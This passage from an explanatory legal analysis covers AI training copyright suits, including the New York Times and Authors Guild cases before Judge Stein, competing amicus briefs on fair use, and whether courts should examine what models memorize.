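The largest dispute of this kind is the group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, including those brought by the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. Judge Stein, who in 2025 allowed the claim over ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* to go ahead, is also hearing these suits. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, summarizes the defense as the claim that the models "learn" from the works rather than reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying for products that compete with their own.

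Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6 but had not ruled when Hendrix wrote on November 11. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Matthew Sag, the law professor who criticized Stein's ruling on summaries, supports neither side but considers the training highly transformative. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that copying does not replace a work if it never communicates the author's expression to a new audience, and that such copying is fair use unless it significantly harms the market. He dismisses "vague assertions" that models absorb expressive value, which seem to include the Copyright Office's view. He wants courts to judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions", so a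 passage that appears once in a thousand attempts would presumably count for little.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and publishers, argues in its brief that training has no transformative purpose, and that even a transformative purpose would not by itself make the use fair. It says the Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol decision undermined many of the cases OpenAI and Microsoft rely on, and that the two California rulings don't help the companies. It also argues that knowingly using pirated books should weigh heavily against fair use.

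The two briefs also disagree about licensing. Sag says that developers can't license content at the scale of the internet. The Copyright Alliance answers that a robust market already exists, and cites agreements such as the one between the *Times* and Amazon. Both may be right, because a developer can negotiate with a large newspaper but not with the owner of every web page. But if Stein agrees with the California judges that lost licensing fees for a transformative use don't count as market harm, this market won't help the publishers.

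Sag and Chhabria disagree less about dilution than it may seem. Sag considers individual copyrights a poor fit for speculative harm to authors as a group, but he accepts that a court may sometimes count "indirect expressive substitution", in which a new work takes sales from an older one without copying it. Chhabria had read an earlier article by Sag as denying that this kind of harm counts at all.

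Stein doesn't have to follow any of the three rulings, since they come from courts in other parts of the country. The *Times* also alleges that GPT-4 reproduced its articles nearly verbatim, and the plaintiffs in *Bartz* made no such allegation. Chhabria thought news was one of the markets most vulnerable to dilution. OpenAI and Microsoft could therefore lose even if Stein accepts everything Alsup said about learning.

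### Should courts look inside the model?

What a program had learned or stored doesn't predict who won:

| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the program | Near-verbatim copies, the judge assumed | Statistics drawn from authors' expression | Patterns linking questions to passages |
| Protected text shown to users | None alleged | At most 50 tokens at a time | None |
| Purpose | Generating new text | A general tool for writing and other tasks | A rival to Westlaw |
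| Market | Competition from new works doesn't count | Dilution counts, but the authors had no evidence | Direct competition |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes | No |

The judge assumed that Anthropic's models could recite the authors' books and still ruled for Anthropic, while Ross lost with a program that could only quote judges. These outcomes fit the questions that the Third Circuit's judges asked at the hearing, which, according to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*, were about what Ross had copied, why it had used the material, and whether its product competed with the original.

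There is a good case for deciding fair use without examining how a model works internally. Section 107 concerns the use of a work, and a judge can usually see a product's purpose and customers without studying its weights. The science is also unsettled, and even a complete map of a model's concepts would not show which of them copyright protects. For a commercial model, the defendant usually controls access to the evidence.

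However, some arguments that courts have accepted depend on facts about the model. Alsup excused the copies inside Claude on the condition that training "reasonably required" them, but nobody had tested whether it did. The curvature edit on OLMo-2, which removed most recitation but not logical reasoning, suggests a way to test this. A company that defends itself by saying that its models learn rather than copy is also making a claim about the models, and it seems fair to ask for evidence.

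Testing outputs can also miss important copies. People can run downloaded weights without the developer's filter, so Alsup's reasoning applies less easily to an open-weight model than to Claude, unless the open-weight model's developer can show that the weights themselves don't readily produce the text.

Courts could have experts measure how much of a plaintiff's book a model can reproduce from its weights and how many attempts it takes, with newer books as a control. The methods already exist, and courts would not have to decide whether the model understands ideas. These measurements would not help an author who complains of market dilution, since a model can produce thousands of competing romance novels without having memorized any.
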